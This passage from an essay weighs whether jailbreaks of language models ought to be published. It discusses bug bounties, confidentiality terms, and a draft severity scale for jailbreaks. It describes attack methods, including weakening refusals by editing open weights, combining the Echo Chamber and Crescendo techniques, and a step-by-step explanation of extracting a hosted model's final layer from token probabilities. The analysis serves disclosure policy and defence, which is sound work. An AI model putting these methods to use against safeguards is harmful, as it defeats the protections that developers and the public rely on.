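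The argument is much stronger for downloadable models. Attackers can search for jailbreaks privately, and some can skip the search by using the model's weights to weaken its refusals, as Zhong and Raghunathan did. A published jailbreak gives these attackers little they need, although it could help people who don't know how to alter a model.

### Whether secrecy hides weak safeguards

Testing a safeguard only against old attacks doesn't show that it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although most of the original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks. Outsiders would have found it much harder to correct those evaluations without access to the designs.

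Disputes over hosted models are hard for outsiders to settle. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have extracted useful information on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Readers couldn't easily tell from the screenshots whether the answers were accurate, or more useful than a weaker model's. Publishing the full exchange would have helped them judge but might have spread the information.

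Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats competition as a separate motive, since a company may keep something secret to win customers even if disclosure would improve security. A developer that competes on safety has a reason not to publicise a successful jailbreak.

Developers of downloadable models have less control over who tests their claims. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that its downloadable gpt-oss models resisted standard jailbreak tests about as well as its hosted o4-mini. Pliny published a jailbreak for gpt-oss almost immediately, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). One successful jailbreak doesn't contradict an average benchmark score, but anyone who doubted OpenAI's claim or Pliny's could download the models and check.

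### Whether other developers need to know

Several companies' models may share a weakness, so a report to one developer can leave the others exposed. Publication reaches them all, including small companies the researcher has never heard of. It also doesn't depend on a developer answering a private report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, cites researchers who found that a change invisible to human readers could disrupt various commercial language systems, and who got little response when they reported it.

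For hosted models, this is mainly an argument for better private reporting channels, because there are few enough leading developers that a researcher could contact them all. For open-weight models, everyone running a copy also needs to know. They usually can't retrain the model, but once they know about the weakness they can add a classifier or switch models.

### How quickly jailbreaks spread

Jailbreaks were circulating widely within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *Don't Listen To Me* cites a CNBC report from February 2023 about a prompt that made the chatbot break its own rules. Such prompts soon became common enough for researchers to study them in their own right, as in *Do Anything Now* (2023), which is named after a well-known one. Chen and colleagues were able to use a popular jailbreak when they tested GPT-4 that year.

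These studies are good evidence that people share jailbreaks, but much weaker evidence that sharing them leads to serious harm. Many people copy a jailbreak out of curiosity or to get a rude joke. The Grok-4 case doesn't show strangers learning from a paper, because NeuralTrust had invented Echo Chamber itself. But NeuralTrust combined it with Crescendo, a method Microsoft researchers had published the year before.

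Threat reports give limited evidence about how publishing jailbreaks affects attacks, because the attackers in Google's 2026 reports didn't necessarily need jailbreaks. The operator of exploit_agent, for example, could have chosen local models with few restrictions. Nobody appears to have measured whether attackers use a jailbreak more after researchers publish it.

The evidence is better for software. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack after the report was higher. This supports limiting what researchers publish about jailbreaks, at least at first, but it can't show how large the effect would be for hosted models, which developers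 can repair much faster.

### A fix made before publication

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows how private reporting can work for a different kind of flaw. The researchers found that they could recover a hosted model's final layer by querying it. This didn't bypass any refusals, but it revealed part of something developers were trying to keep secret.

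A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before choosing the next one. It calculates the scores as

scores = W × g(p)

where p is the prompt, g(p) is a list of h numbers that the model has calculated from it, and W is the table of weights in the final layer. The vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens, but h is much smaller, perhaps 2,048. However the prompt changes, the 100,000 scores can vary in only h independent ways.

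Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and h = 2. Two prompts produce the scores (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and a third produces (2, 3, 5). The third list is twice the first plus three times the second, so it adds nothing new, and neither will any later list. An observer can find h by sending prompts until the answers stop adding anything new. When the researchers tried this on an open model, the count stopped at 2,048, the correct figure. With more calculation, the observer can recover W itself from the same lists, apart from a transformation that the observer can't determine.

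Companies that hosted models didn't show customers every token's score, but some showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to reconstruct all the scores. They extracted the final layers of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

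"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting layers of OpenAI's models with the company's prior approval. The researchers checked the results with OpenAI and then deleted the data. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, as well as several popular services that weren't, in case a variant worked there. OpenAI and Google changed their services before the paper came out. Another group had independently found much the same weakness, so a long delay in publishing would have protected the services less than the researchers might have hoped.

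This case was unusually easy to repair because the attack depended on particular features, which the companies could restrict, although honest customers would lose some use of them. A jailbreak uses a model's ability to respond to ordinary text, which a developer can't switch off. A fixed deadline like Project Zero's 90 days would also be harder to apply to jailbreaks, since the developer may have blocked every known example by then without removing the weakness.

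### Bounties and confidentiality

By late 2026, the leading developers were paying people to report jailbreaks privately. OpenAI opened applications in April for a programme on dangerous biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised the full $25,000 only to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five test questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. Anyone who delayed reporting a jailbreak therefore risked losing that reward to someone else.

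In July, OpenAI made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000, according to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). OpenAI selects participants from applicants and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which under the April terms covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. This secrecy is sensible when a prompt could help someone make a biological weapon, but it means participants can't freely tell the public how well the safeguards worked.

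Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate channel for reporting vulnerabilities and moved those reports into its bounty programme. When it restored Fable 5, it opened a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier scheme that paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a classifier system that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Testing before release is safer because no customer is using the system while the company repairs it.

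A bounty's terms bind only the people who sign up for it. OpenAI launched a $500,000 challenge alongside gpt-oss, but Pliny posted a gpt-oss jailbreak publicly, which Dataconomy thought had probably made it ineligible. Some people value publicity more than the chance of a prize, and others object to the confidentiality terms.

Researchers who don't join a bounty can still publish selectively. They might describe the type of weakness and give success rates for each model, but send the prompt only to the developers. Grover's creators did something similar in 2019. They published their code but made researchers email them for the larger model's weights, which they released to everyone several months later.

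### Sharing reports between developers

Developers don't yet agree on which jailbreaks are serious. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it developed with its Project Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and the score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

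A jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been dangerous if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A technique gets the full score for availability if it is already public, and none if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its rating. This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it also gives researchers a reason to publish when a company has ignored their report. Assessors can also raise the final rating when a developer can't fix the weakness quickly.

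Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the new safeguards. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, among others. A common scale would help companies decide which reports to pass on, but they would still have to trust one another with the details, which Microsoft has already found difficult with MAPP.
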